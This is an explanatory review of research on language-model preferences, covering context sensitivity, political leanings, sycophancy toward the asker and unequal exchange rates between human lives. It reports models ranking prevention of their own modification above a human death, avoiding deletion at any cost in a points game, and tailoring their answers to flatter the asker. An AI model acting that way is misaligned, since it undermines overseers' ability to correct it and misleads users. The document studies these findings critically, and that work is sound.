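Reasoning had a larger effect, at least for the GPT-5.4 models. It raised the strict score by 32.9 percentage points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for the full model. But the gain was only 4.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 2.1 for Nemotron-3-Super, and GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score fell by 8.8 points. The benefit may therefore depend on how OpenAI trained its models. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a significant upward trend in all six models tested with and without it, so some of the improvement could come from flatter curves rather than a better response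 to each step.

*Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025), an earlier IBM study, found little benefit from reasoning. It gave ten models opinion questions on 20 topics, such as free speech, immigration and surrogacy. The models answered directly, after writing out their reasoning, or after reviewing that reasoning. Each question came up five times. Nine of the ten models gave slightly less stable answers with reasoning than without it. On a scale where 1 means identical answers every time, the average fell from 0.92 for direct answers to 0.90 with reasoning and 0.88 after review.

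Kour and colleagues also measured whether a model took a similar position on different questions about the same topic. The average score rose from about 0.52 to 0.53 with reasoning and to 0.56 after review. Some newer versions were less consistent than their predecessors. The score for direct answers fell from 0.57 to 0.45 between DeepSeek 2.5 and DeepSeek 3, and from 0.56 to 0.42 between two versions of IBM's Granite. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo when answering directly, but slightly lower with reasoning.

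This score favours models with weak opinions. Kour and colleagues calculate it from the spread of a model's answers between the two ends of a topic, so a model that always answers "neutral" gets a perfect score. A model that supports free speech but wants limits on harassment loses points, even if its position makes sense. This scoring method probably explains part of the strong negative correlation they found between consistency and firm opinions.

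The two studies used different models and measured different things. Kour and colleagues asked models from 2024 and early 2025 to explain themselves, while most of the systems that Ajayi and colleagues compared had a built-in reasoning mode. Reasoning can also make answers fit the order of a ladder better but vary more from one run to the next. For an office that asks about each case once, the extra variation matters as much as the better order.

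### The same choice in another task

Real users seldom ask a model which state of the world it prefers, but the model still makes choices when it writes them a news article or a school essay. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) studied the effect of this *deployment context* using more than 1.2 million choices by five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers asked the same two-option questions as part of four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script) and once with no task. For each task, they named it in the first line of the prompt and, after the options, told the model to reason within it. The model could write a few hundred words of reasoning before choosing A or B. The researchers found similar patterns with the older format, in which models answer without explanation.

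In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including which is more democratic and which has "better vibes". Trhlik and colleagues compared the tasks two at a time for each model and trait, and found significant differences in 37% of cases. For Llama 3.3 70B, they also found that rewording the question made a significant difference in 10% of cases, and changing how much randomness the model uses did so in 5%. The 2025 robustness checks didn't include a change of task.

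The other experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in different regions, sums of money, animals saved and changes to the AI itself. Every task put the outcomes in roughly the same order, and the average correlation between rankings from different tasks was 0.96. But on average, 60.8% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. World events such as nuclear war were the most stable, while animals and human lives were among the least. Extreme outcomes can keep the overall correlation high even when the order of similar outcomes changes a lot.

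Exchange rates between outcomes varied more across contexts. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one fitted utility by the other in each of the five contexts, counting "no change" as zero, and compared the highest ratio with the lowest. For the median pair, the highest was 2.47 times the lowest. Any two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. When they compared human lives with money, the median factor was 1.89, so the price a model puts on a life can nearly double between tasks.

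These factors reflect both real changes and some effects of the method. The 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts, so it includes noise as well as the effect of the task. Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If the denominator rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio halves, even though the outcome has hardly moved on the utility scale. For Mistral Small 4, the factor exceeded 155 in the most extreme 5% of pairs, and near-zero utilities may well be the reason. The median is less affected by them.

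Changing the task can reverse a model's choice even when a life is at stake. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing modification of the AI above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts, so a safety tester who used only the neutral question would have missed it.

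One explanation is that the models write what each audience would expect. A ghostwriter may defend one policy for a trade union and another for an employers' group without changing her own opinion. Trhlik and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user wants. The difference may not matter much to a person relying on the output, but it matters to a developer trying to fix the problem, because wrong inferences about the audience and unstable values need different remedies.

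Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least. If more capable models respond better to what each task requires, they may become less consistent across tasks as they become more consistent within one. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since the sample has only five models.

A model's preference can vary between tasks and still be consistent within one task. *IssueBench* (2025) examined the stances models take when helping users write about 212 issues. Every model had a clear default stance on at least 70% of them. GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in most of its texts on 180 issues, including some on which it was usually neutral, and it consistently leaned for or against on 111. An office that uses a model for one kind of writing could therefore see the same lean every day, even if the model's answers to a questionnaire would have suggested a different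 one.

### Trade-offs and divisive issues

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested whether models weigh a penalty more heavily as it grows. They used a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. The prompt told the model to maximise its points but added a penalty for picking 3, such as less computing power, more human oversight or deletion. The penalty ranged from 0 to 10, and the researchers asked 50 times at each level. In another version, picking 2 gave the model free time.

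A model with a preference against the penalty should give up the extra point once the penalty gets high enough. Mikaelson and colleagues counted a result as coherent if the model changed its choice gradually or switched once at a threshold. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and incentive met this standard. Another 17 showed a weak response, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. The most coherent result came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which picked 3 steadily less often as restrictions on its capabilities increased.

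The 26 results with no trade-off are not evidence of incoherence. The prompt set the goal of maximising points, and a model that always picks 3 follows it perfectly. Claude Opus 4.1 ignored every incentive except deletion, which it avoided at any level above zero. Its preferences are as clear as those of a person who accepts any inconvenience for money but refuses to risk death.

Better evidence of incoherence comes from the 22 combinations in which choices moved back and forth, or changed irregularly, as the penalty grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 3 anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time across levels of capability restriction, but the rate changed too irregularly to count as a threshold. As with the ladders, a small reversal can count as a failure even when the model clearly responds to the penalty. The experiment also concerned what happens to the AI itself, a subject on which developers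 may train models to answer in particular ways. It is weaker evidence of how a model would weigh the merits of two grant applications.

In *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, Nikolaev (2026) asked models about questions that divide people on the same side of politics, such as nuclear power and the regulation of sex work. Models answered on a five-point scale from support for one option to support for the other. They rarely chose the neutral midpoint, and their answers were often incoherent.

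This limits what anyone can infer from a model's overall political position. You can't tell from a left-leaning score whether a model supports nuclear power, because left-wing parties disagree about it. This also complicates Khan and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o always chose the neutral option when comparing the value of lives in different countries. When models can stay neutral, whether they do seems to depend on the subject. Comparing nationalities is a familiar test of a chatbot's fairness, while questions about energy policy look more like requests for an opinion.

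### How similar models are to each other

To compare models, Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a list of numbers and calculated the *cosine similarity* between pairs of lists. A value of 1 means the two lists have the same proportions. More capable models had more similar utilities. Among models with similar MMLU scores, utilities also varied less at higher scores.

Some agreement is unsurprising when the list contains both disasters and gifts. Two people from different parties will both prefer a bicycle to a nuclear war, and if enough comparisons are that easy, their utilities will look very similar. But Nikolaev found that large and small models also agreed to a remarkable degree on the divisive issues where they took a stance.

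*MillStone* (2025) gives counterexamples. On twelve controversial issues, the share of answers on a given side differed by more than 80 percentage points between some pair of models. For sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement, the share was 100% for Llama 3.1 405B and 2.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even two models from the same company differed widely on gun control, where the share was 98.9% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 14.4% for Claude Opus 4.

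These are the largest gaps on selected issues, so they don't show how much models differ on average. Many involve Llama 3.1 8B, and Mazeika and colleagues expected small models to differ more. But the gap on sanctuary cities is between two capable models. An organisation can't assume that models from different suppliers, or old and new versions from the same supplier, will lean the same way on the issue it cares about.

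### What the preferences can predict

The broad ranking of outcomes is the most reliable part of the structure. It holds across rewordings and tasks, so a questionnaire can predict what a model will do when the options are far apart in the ranking. A model that values saving lives above receiving money will probably keep that order in a news article or a school essay. But people seldom need advice on such easy choices, and the ranking is least stable for close ones, such as an official's decision about which of two good projects to fund.

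Fitted utilities can still be useful for close choices if the test matches the task. An office that asks the same kind of question thousands of times could fit utilities to a sample of the answers and check how well they predict the rest. If they predict well, the office knows which options its model tends to favor on that kind of question. The test would have to use the same instructions as the actual task and allow the same amount of reasoning, because either can change the result.

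Coherence across degrees mainly helps predict averages. A recruiter can expect stronger applications to do better over a large batch, since the models usually favor an application more when it improves. But an applicant who gains a qualification may still drop below a rival.

Exchange rates don't transfer well enough between tasks to predict the size of a bias. If a questionnaire suggests that a model values one group twice as much as another, the factor in casework could be larger or much smaller. The questionnaire figure is a reason to test the casework directly, but multiplying it by the number of cases would not give a valid estimate of harm.

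This evidence doesn't establish the strongest claim, that a single set of values guides a model's choices across tasks. The lottery results and the probes suggest that a model's answers are not all unrelated, but the probes don't show what causes a choice. The changes between tasks are hard to reconcile with fixed exchange rates. Even without a single set of values, a model can have a systematic bias in one task.

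## Political leanings and how far they depend on the test

A model's *political leaning* is the side of a political dispute that its answers favour on a given test. The definition is specific to a test because a model can lean left on one and score as centrist on another.

Researchers use three main kinds of test. In a questionnaire, the model rates its agreement with a series of statements or proposals. The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". It converts the answers into two coordinates, one for economic left and right and one for libertarian and authoritarian views. In a forced choice, the model picks which of two policies it prefers. In a vote, the model answers yes or no to a concrete proposal, such as a bill. These tests can give different results for the same person, as well as for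 the same model. Someone may agree that the rich should pay more tax, prefer a wealth tax to a higher fuel duty, and still vote against a particular wealth tax because it would be hard to collect.

Researchers began giving chatbots political questionnaires soon after ChatGPT appeared, and the answers were usually left of centre. Later studies found the same result across dozens of models and several countries, as Barmettler recounts in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026).

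### A map of policies and politicians

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 150 policy outcomes for the United States, in areas such as healthcare, education and immigration, and used forced choices to fit a utility to each one. One outcome was abolishing the federal death penalty and giving states incentives to follow. For comparison, they had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B simulate the preferences of more than 30 political figures and party averages.

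Each model or simulated politician then has 150 utilities, which is too many to draw. *Principal component analysis* reduces them to a few scores that keep as much of the variation as possible. The first score is a weighted sum:

z = w₁(u₁ − ū₁) + w₂(u₂ − ū₂) + … + w₁₅₀(u₁₅₀ − ū₁₅₀)

Here uⱼ is the utility of policy j for one model or politician, ūⱼ is its average across all the models and politicians on the map, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. These weights spread the scores as widely as possible. A second set of weights captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and the two scores give each model's or politician's position on the map.

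Suppose there are only three policies. One politician gives a carbon tax +1 and a border wall −1, another gives them −1 and +1, and both feel the same about repairing bridges. The weights that separate the two politicians best are about 0.71 for the tax, −0.71 for the wall and 0 for the bridges. The first politician scores 1.4 and the second −1.4. The calculation uses no left or right labels, so a researcher has to work out what the axis means by looking at which politicians are at each end.

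On the map by Mazeika and colleagues, the main axis separated left from right, and the language models were close together. The researchers consider this consistent with earlier reports that models lean left. However, Llama simulated the politicians' answers. It may exaggerate the differences between the parties, and its knowledge ends in December 2023. The map is therefore better evidence of the models' similarity to one another than of their distance from any real senator.

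### Swiss questions and Swiss votes

Barmettler compared language models' answers to policy questions with those of Swiss politicians. The questions came from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. It asks 75 of them, such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Before the 2023 election, 184 of the candidates who went on to win seats in the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, had answered them. Barmettler asked 72 models the same questions in German and analysed the 66 that gave enough answers.

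The four possible answers count as 0 (no), 25 (rather no), 75 (rather yes) and 100 (yes). If d is the difference between a model's answer and a politician's, their agreement is:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average of d² / 10,000)

A model that answers "rather yes" when the politician answers "yes" scores 93.75 on that question, and one that answers "no" scores 0.

The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Barmettler also mapped the models and politicians, leaving out eight questions about budgets and using only the politicians' answers to set the axes, so that the models could not distort them. The 66 models formed a tight group to the left of the average member of parliament, but the parties closest to the middle of that group were the Green Liberals and The Centre. "Left-leaning" here means moderately left of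 a parliament in which the Swiss People's Party is the largest group. Barmettler detected no difference between Chinese and Western models or between open and closed ones.

Barmettler gave nine leading models 48 proposals on which the Swiss voted between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main test, each model was given a short summary from the government's official booklet and asked to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, so the main results cover the other eight models. Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations.

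On the referendums, the leftward lean disappeared and the models moved to the centre, with no clear lean to the right. The eight models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with The Centre on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referendums. Barmettler also calculated, for each model, the correlation between a party's position from left to right and the model's agreement with it. The average rose from −0.77 on the questionnaire to +0.34 on the referendums. The correlation rose for all eight models, but none of the referendum correlations was statistically significant by itself.

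Part of the explanation may be that some models are reluctant to approve anything. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones. A model that always votes no, whatever the proposal, agrees with each party as often as that party recommends a no. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so such a model looks closer to the centre-right. This cannot explain the results of the other six models, whose yes rates did not differ significantly from 50%.

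The contrast between questionnaire and vote is also hard to interpret, because the two tests cover different topics and the questionnaire includes concrete questions, such as one about a wage of 4,000 francs. Putting the same proposal in both forms would be a better test. Barmettler found that a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes (a correlation of −0.25). But with eight models, only a correlation beyond about ±0.74 would be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

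Memory is another problem, because the models may have read the results. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome of 97.9% of the referendums. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy for votes held after a model's release, though two of the models had only eight such votes each. Memory could help explain the move to the centre, although Barmettler argues that it can't, since knowing the result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. If centrist parties win more referendums than left-wing ones, a model that repeats the results will agree more with the centrist parties. But Grok matched only 60.4% of the outcomes, so memory can't account for every model.

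Each model voted in Switzerland's four national languages. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer in all four, and how often it voted yes in each.

| Model | Same answer in all four | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
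| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

A model that tossed a coin each time would give four identical answers 12.5% of the time, so even Mistral's answers were not just chance. But a model that always answered no would score 100%, so this measure makes Grok look better than it should. Mistral's 82% in Romansh is based on about 28 answers, because it refused the rest. The differences between languages did not follow the real voting gap between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland, although 48 votes are too few to rule out a weak connection. Llama answered yes to these proposals almost every time in Italian, but answered no about a third of the time in German.

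### Who is asking

Language models tend to adapt their answers to what the user seems to want, much as people adjust their survey answers to the interviewer. Researchers call this tendency in models *sycophancy*. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much it affects answers to political questionnaires. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They kept the questions the same and changed only what the asker said about themselves.

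Most of the questions came from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, so Törnberg and Schimmel knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. They measured the average number of steps on the answer scale between the model and each group. Suppose the options are "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", and the model picks "agree". If 60% of Democrats strongly agree, 30% agree and 10% disagree, the model is on average 0.7 steps from a Democrat. If 10% of Republicans strongly agree, 20% agree, 40% disagree and 30% strongly disagree, it is on average 1.1 steps from a Republican, so it is closer to the Democrats on that question.

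The table gives the results for the 500 questions that divide the parties most. Each range runs from the lowest of the six models to the highest.

| Introduction before the question | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

With the Republican introduction, the share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models became closer to Republicans on most questions. The Democratic introduction raised the share by only 10 to 17 points. On the Political Compass Test, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47 when the asker was a Republican.

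Törnberg and Schimmel report that the shift to the right was 8.0 times as large as the shift to the left, measured by distance from the asker's party. That ratio is unstable because the leftward shift is so small. In repeat runs, which measured distance from Democrats, the Democratic introduction had an average effect of about zero, while the effect of the Republican introduction barely changed.

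The models also had much less room to move left. Measured from the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the Democratic introduction closed nearly 60% of the gap to 100%, and the Republican one closed just over 60% of the gap to zero. On this rough measure, the models accommodated both askers about equally but started closer to the Democrat.

Törnberg and Schimmel think models tailor their answers to the asker even when the question has no introduction. A multiple-choice political question on its own looks like a researcher's test, and a model may give the answer it expects a researcher would like. When models were asked to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar person. When asked which answer the asker wanted to hear, models picked the Democratic-favoured one 75% of the time. Adding an introduction from a university researcher hardly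 changed the answers, as one would expect if the models had already assumed a researcher was asking.

So a questionnaire partly measures a model's guess about who is asking, though it is unclear how much. The models rated the presumed asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the middle. A model might also name the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants because it treats that answer as correct and expects a researcher to want correct answers. In that case the leaning would explain the guess. The leaning also remained when the asker claimed to be a retiree, a student or an ordinary American, and these introductions moved the answers less than a tenth as much as the Republican one did.

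Another objection is that "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" sounds a little like a request to answer as a Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. But they found a smaller shift in the same direction when the asker was a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and that introduction is hard to mistake for a request to play a role.

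Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on news items for a user instead of answering multiple-choice questions. Some prompts described the user's political type, some included the user's opinion, and some did both. Models that were easily swayed by the user's opinion were not necessarily swayed by the user's political type, or the reverse. When a prompt included both, the effect was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. A newspaper therefore couldn't use a single sycophancy score to predict how a model will treat a reader whose politics the model knows but who hasn't expressed an opinion.

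### Why one pass is not enough

Even when the asker is anonymous, the details of a questionnaire can change the result. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight open-weight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They varied the language (14 in all), the instructions, the format and order of the answers, and several other features. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sampled 300 for each model and condition, using each language and wording about equally often.

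Changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the test's scale from −10 to 10. A shift of that size would leave Gemma 3 12B, with its average economic score of −2.73, on the left, but it could move a model with a score of −0.4 to the right. A single run in one language and one wording cannot show how much of the score comes from the model and how much from those choices.

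The order of the options alone can make a model appear to hold a political position. Debevc and colleagues worked out how the website scores answers and found that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", gets an economic score of 0 and a social score of +4.36. It would look clearly authoritarian even though its answers don't depend on the statements. Averaging over reversed orders, as the forced-choice tests do, brings the social score to zero.

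A score of zero is ambiguous for the same reason. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the centre, but its answers pointed left or right no more consistently than random ones, so its score is not evidence of centrist views. In larger models, the share of economic answers that pointed left rose to 71% for Gemma 3 27B and 67% for Qwen 3 32B. Both models lean left on this test, but about three in ten of their economic answers pointed right.

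### Where the leaning may come from

Researchers have proposed three main causes, and the evidence for all of them is incomplete.

The most obvious possible cause of the lean is training text, since a model that reads mostly left-leaning writing may reproduce it. According to *MillStone*, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that training models on politically slanted text shifted their answers. This shows that training text can cause a lean, but not that it did so in commercial models. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text makes large models alike, but they have not tested this. Barmettler thinks the text is not the main cause of the similarity, because Chinese and Western models took similar positions when answering in German. That argument is weak if Chinese and Western developers train on much of the same web text.

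Later in training, companies use human feedback, showing people several answers from a model and rewarding the model for producing the kind they prefer. Barmettler cites Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that this feedback moved models' opinions towards those of liberal and higher-income people. *MillStone* cites Rozado (2024), who found that models were fairly neutral before the later stages of training and leaned left afterwards.

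This before-and-after difference is the best evidence that later training matters. However, a model without this training is bad at following instructions, so its score may be near zero only because its answers are nearly random, as with Gemma 3 1B. The later stages also include more than human ratings, so to isolate the raters' effect, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with raters of different politics, and give both versions the same test. Rewarding answers that people like could also explain why models accommodate the asker.

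Developers also write rules about politics. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), Khetan and Khetan quote a rule from xAI's standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok, that allows Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and look for a non-partisan one. They tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work, and had other LLMs score the responses from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, while Grok averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero.

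Khetan and Khetan did not compare Grok with and without the rule, so it is unclear whether the rule explains why Grok scored differently from the other seven models. xAI may also have trained Grok differently. The zero point of the scale is also doubtful, because the judges scored a deliberately balanced response about 15 points to the left. If that score is taken as the center, the other seven models lean less far left, and Grok leans right.

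Refusals are a more visible sign of a developer's choices. In *MillStone*, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of its answers. It declined much less often when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. A rule against taking sides affects whether a model takes a side but doesn't determine which one.

### From a score to a decision

The best-supported claim is that most chat models tested in 2025 and early 2026 lean moderately left when they answer questionnaires without being told who is asking. This holds for US and Swiss questions and for models from several countries, but not for models too small to answer consistently. The evidence also supports a similar lean in models from early 2025 when they are forced to choose between US policies, measured against simulated politicians. On Swiss referendums, the eight models tested mostly sided with centrist parties.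 Nobody has shown whether they would do the same with bills in another country.

None of these overall scores can predict a decision by itself, because each averages many topics and a decision concerns one. On the Swiss questionnaire, the models were significantly left of parliament in 9 of 13 policy areas, but not in security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media.

Real tasks also contain information that questionnaires leave out, such as the arguments for a grant in an application, and arguments can change a model's stance. *MillStone* covers 107 disputed issues, from book bans in schools to fighting in ice hockey. With no arguments in the prompt, models took the same side at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of model-issue pairs. When the prompt contained arguments from authoritative sources, all nine models changed their stance on many issues. An official therefore can't tell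 from a model's starting position alone what stance it will take after reading an application.

Debevc and colleagues tested the link between political scores and decisions. Telling Gemma 3 12B to adopt a free-market outlook moved its economic score from −2.73 to +6.94, and telling it to adopt a Marxist one moved the score to −7.42. The researchers then gave all eight models political roles and asked them whether online posts were hate speech. The choice of role and its wording each typically changed the average probability of a "hate speech" verdict by 0.02 to 0.14. Large shifts in political scores did not produce comparably large changes in the verdicts, though a change of 0.14 could still matter for borderline posts.

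A model that gets a neutral score can still be politically biased. For example, it can decline to state an opinion but write a stronger essay for one party than for the other. Companies that test their models for political balance have to test for this covert bias separately.

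## Unequal weights on lives, countries and AI systems

Voters disagree about which political leaning is right, but most people think a rescue service should give callers the same help whatever their nationality or religion. Weighing lives by nationality is therefore easier to call an error than a political leaning is, because it breaks a rule that a model's users probably accept. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o weighed lives this way. They expressed the difference as an *exchange rate*, the number of units of one good that a model treats as equal to one unit of another. Someone who would give up at most three apples for a mango has an exchange rate of three apples to the mango.

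### How to calculate an exchange rate

The questions vary both the group and the number of people. For example, one option might be that 600 Christians survive a terminal illness, and the other that 500 Muslims do. The forced choices give a utility for each combination of group and number, and the researchers then fit a curve to each group's utilities:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people and ln is the natural logarithm. Because ln(1) = 0, b is the utility of saving one person. The slope a measures how much utility rises with N. Each doubling of N adds about 0.69a, so going from 100 people to 200 adds as much utility as going from one to two.

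The exchange rate comes from finding the quantities that have equal utility. If groups X and Y have the same slope, then:

a·ln(N_X) + b_X = a·ln(N_Y) + b_Y

N_X / N_Y = e^((b_Y − b_X) / a)

Suppose b is 0.7 higher for Y than for X. With a slope of 1, the rate is e^0.7, or about 2, so about two people from X count as much as one from Y. With a slope of 0.3, the rate is e^2.33, or about 10. These figures illustrate the formula and were not measured from any model.

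In both cases, the model has the same preference between one person from X and one from Y. If each utility has a variance of 0.5, it picks the person from Y 76% of the time. The cases differ only in how strongly the model responds to the number of people. When that response is weak, a small preference can produce a large exchange rate. Similarly, someone who hardly notices how many biscuits are in a packet will want an enormous packet of their second favourite before they give up their favourite, even if they like the two almost equally.

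When the slopes differ, the rate depends on how many people are involved. Suppose X has a slope of 0.5 and a b of 0, and Y has a slope of 0.3 and a b of 0.7. One person from Y is worth about four from X, but 100 people from Y are worth only about 64 from X. A single published rate would not show that the model favours Y in small emergencies and X in large ones.

If a model's utility is logarithmic in the number of people saved, and the model values gambles at their average utility, it is indifferent between saving ten people for certain and tossing a coin to save either one person or 100. Few rescue planners would consider these options equal, because the toss saves about 50 people on average.

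The method doesn't require utilities to follow a logarithm, but Mazeika and colleagues report that the curve often fits very well. They dropped any group or individual whose average squared error was above 0.05, a cut-off that allows a typical error of about 0.22 at each quantity. If the fitted b were wrong by that much, the rate would change by a factor of 1.25 with a slope of 1, but by a factor of 2.1 with a slope of 0.3. The error in b should be smaller, because the curve averages over several quantities, but the calculation shows that the largest rates are also likely to be the least precise.

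### What GPT-4o's choices implied

GPT-4o treated roughly ten lives in the United States as equal to one in Japan. It also valued US lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. It treated about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life.

By the formula, a rate of ten could reflect a very strong preference or a moderate one, so a reader also needs the slopes to tell which. With equal slopes of 1 and variances of 0.5, GPT-4o would save one Japanese person over one American about 99% of the time, but with slopes of 0.3 and the same variances, it would do so about 76% of the time.

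Mazeika and colleagues also compared how GPT-4o values the wellbeing of particular people and AI systems, measured in quality-adjusted life years. This unit from health economics counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. The 2025 NeurIPS version of the paper mentions a preference for AIs over animals as another example.

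The researchers call GPT-4o's preference for its own wellbeing selfish, but part of that preference may come from the word "you", which in most text refers to a human reader. A critic who reran parts of the study on the smaller GPT-4o-mini found that it valued life years much more when they went to "you" than when a note added that "you" meant an AI assistant. It valued them least when they went to an AI assistant that the question didn't call "you". The critic didn't repeat this test on GPT-4o, and the wording wouldn't explain why GPT-4o ranked other AI systems above some people. It is also unclear what a year in full health would mean for a program.

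### Newer models

In late 2025, an independent blogger used a similar method to repeat the measurement on newer models. The tests covered race, sex, religion and immigration status, and the table shows some of the results on race and sex.

| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A white life is worth 1/8 of a Black life and 1/18 of a South Asian life | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 white lives are worth 8 Black lives or 5.9 South Asian lives | A man's life is worth about 2/3 of a woman's |
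| GPT-5 | Nearly equal, except that a white life is worth 1/20 of the others | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | White lives are worth less | A woman's life is worth 4.35 times a man's |
| Grok 4 Fast | Roughly equal | Roughly equal |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave almost the same results on race as GPT-5. The blogger thinks xAI made Grok 4 Fast even-handed on purpose, but offers no direct evidence.

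If these rates are right, the pattern persisted after GPT-4o and appears in models from more than one company and country. This supports the concern that switching supplier may not remove a bias. But the models disagreed about immigrants. DeepSeek V3.1 valued a native-born American's life at 4.33 times a skilled immigrant's, while GPT-5 valued the lives of most groups of immigrants at two to three times those of native-born Americans.

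The immigration results also show how much the rates depend on labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other group in the set and "illegal aliens" below every group except officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations. The two labels usually refer to the same people, so the model can't have a fixed value for their lives. It seems to respond to the tone of the words, since sympathetic writers tend to use the first term and hostile writers the second. This could still cause unequal treatment if two officials described the same applicant differently.

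Haiku's exchange rate between undocumented immigrants and ICE officers was about 7,000 to one. A figure this large can result from extending a flat curve far beyond the numbers in the questions, so it is better evidence of which group the model favours than of how many officers it would let die.

### The dispute over the question

Someone can prefer one piece of news to another without being willing to act on that preference, as with the firefighters and the mug. The critic argued that the original question about lives had this problem. It asked which state of the world the model preferred, but did not say what would happen to the people in the other option. A model could assume that those people would be fine, or that its answer would not affect them.

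News of a rescue can also carry other information. The critic gave the example of malaria, which is common in Nigeria. Hearing that a Nigerian has recovered from it is good news, because the recovery is the main thing you learn. If you hear that an American has recovered, you also learn that an American caught malaria, which could mean an outbreak. You might therefore prefer the Nigerian news even if you value the two lives equally.

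To test this, the critic reran the experiment with both groups' fates in each option. The model read that 600 Christians survived and 500 Muslims died, or the reverse, instead of only that 600 Christians survived. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Both fates included |
|---|---|---|
| US lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives equal to one Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
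| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives equal to one Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but the differences became much smaller. The critic doubted that the ratio of 1.4 was distinguishable from equality, given the noise. Even with the original wording, the critic found a ratio of 6.2 US lives to one Japanese life, compared with roughly ten in the published result. The critic had changed the code to read the model's probabilities directly instead of counting repeated answers, but didn't expect this to matter much.

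Mantas Mazeika, the 2025 paper's first author, replied that the study deliberately asked the model to compare pieces of news. It was meant to test how a model evaluates the world after learning that something has happened, so he would not expect a question with different implications to produce the same utilities. He still thought it fair to say that the model valued lives in one country above lives in another. He also rejected the malaria comparison because the actual question mentioned only a terminal illness, and people everywhere die of those.

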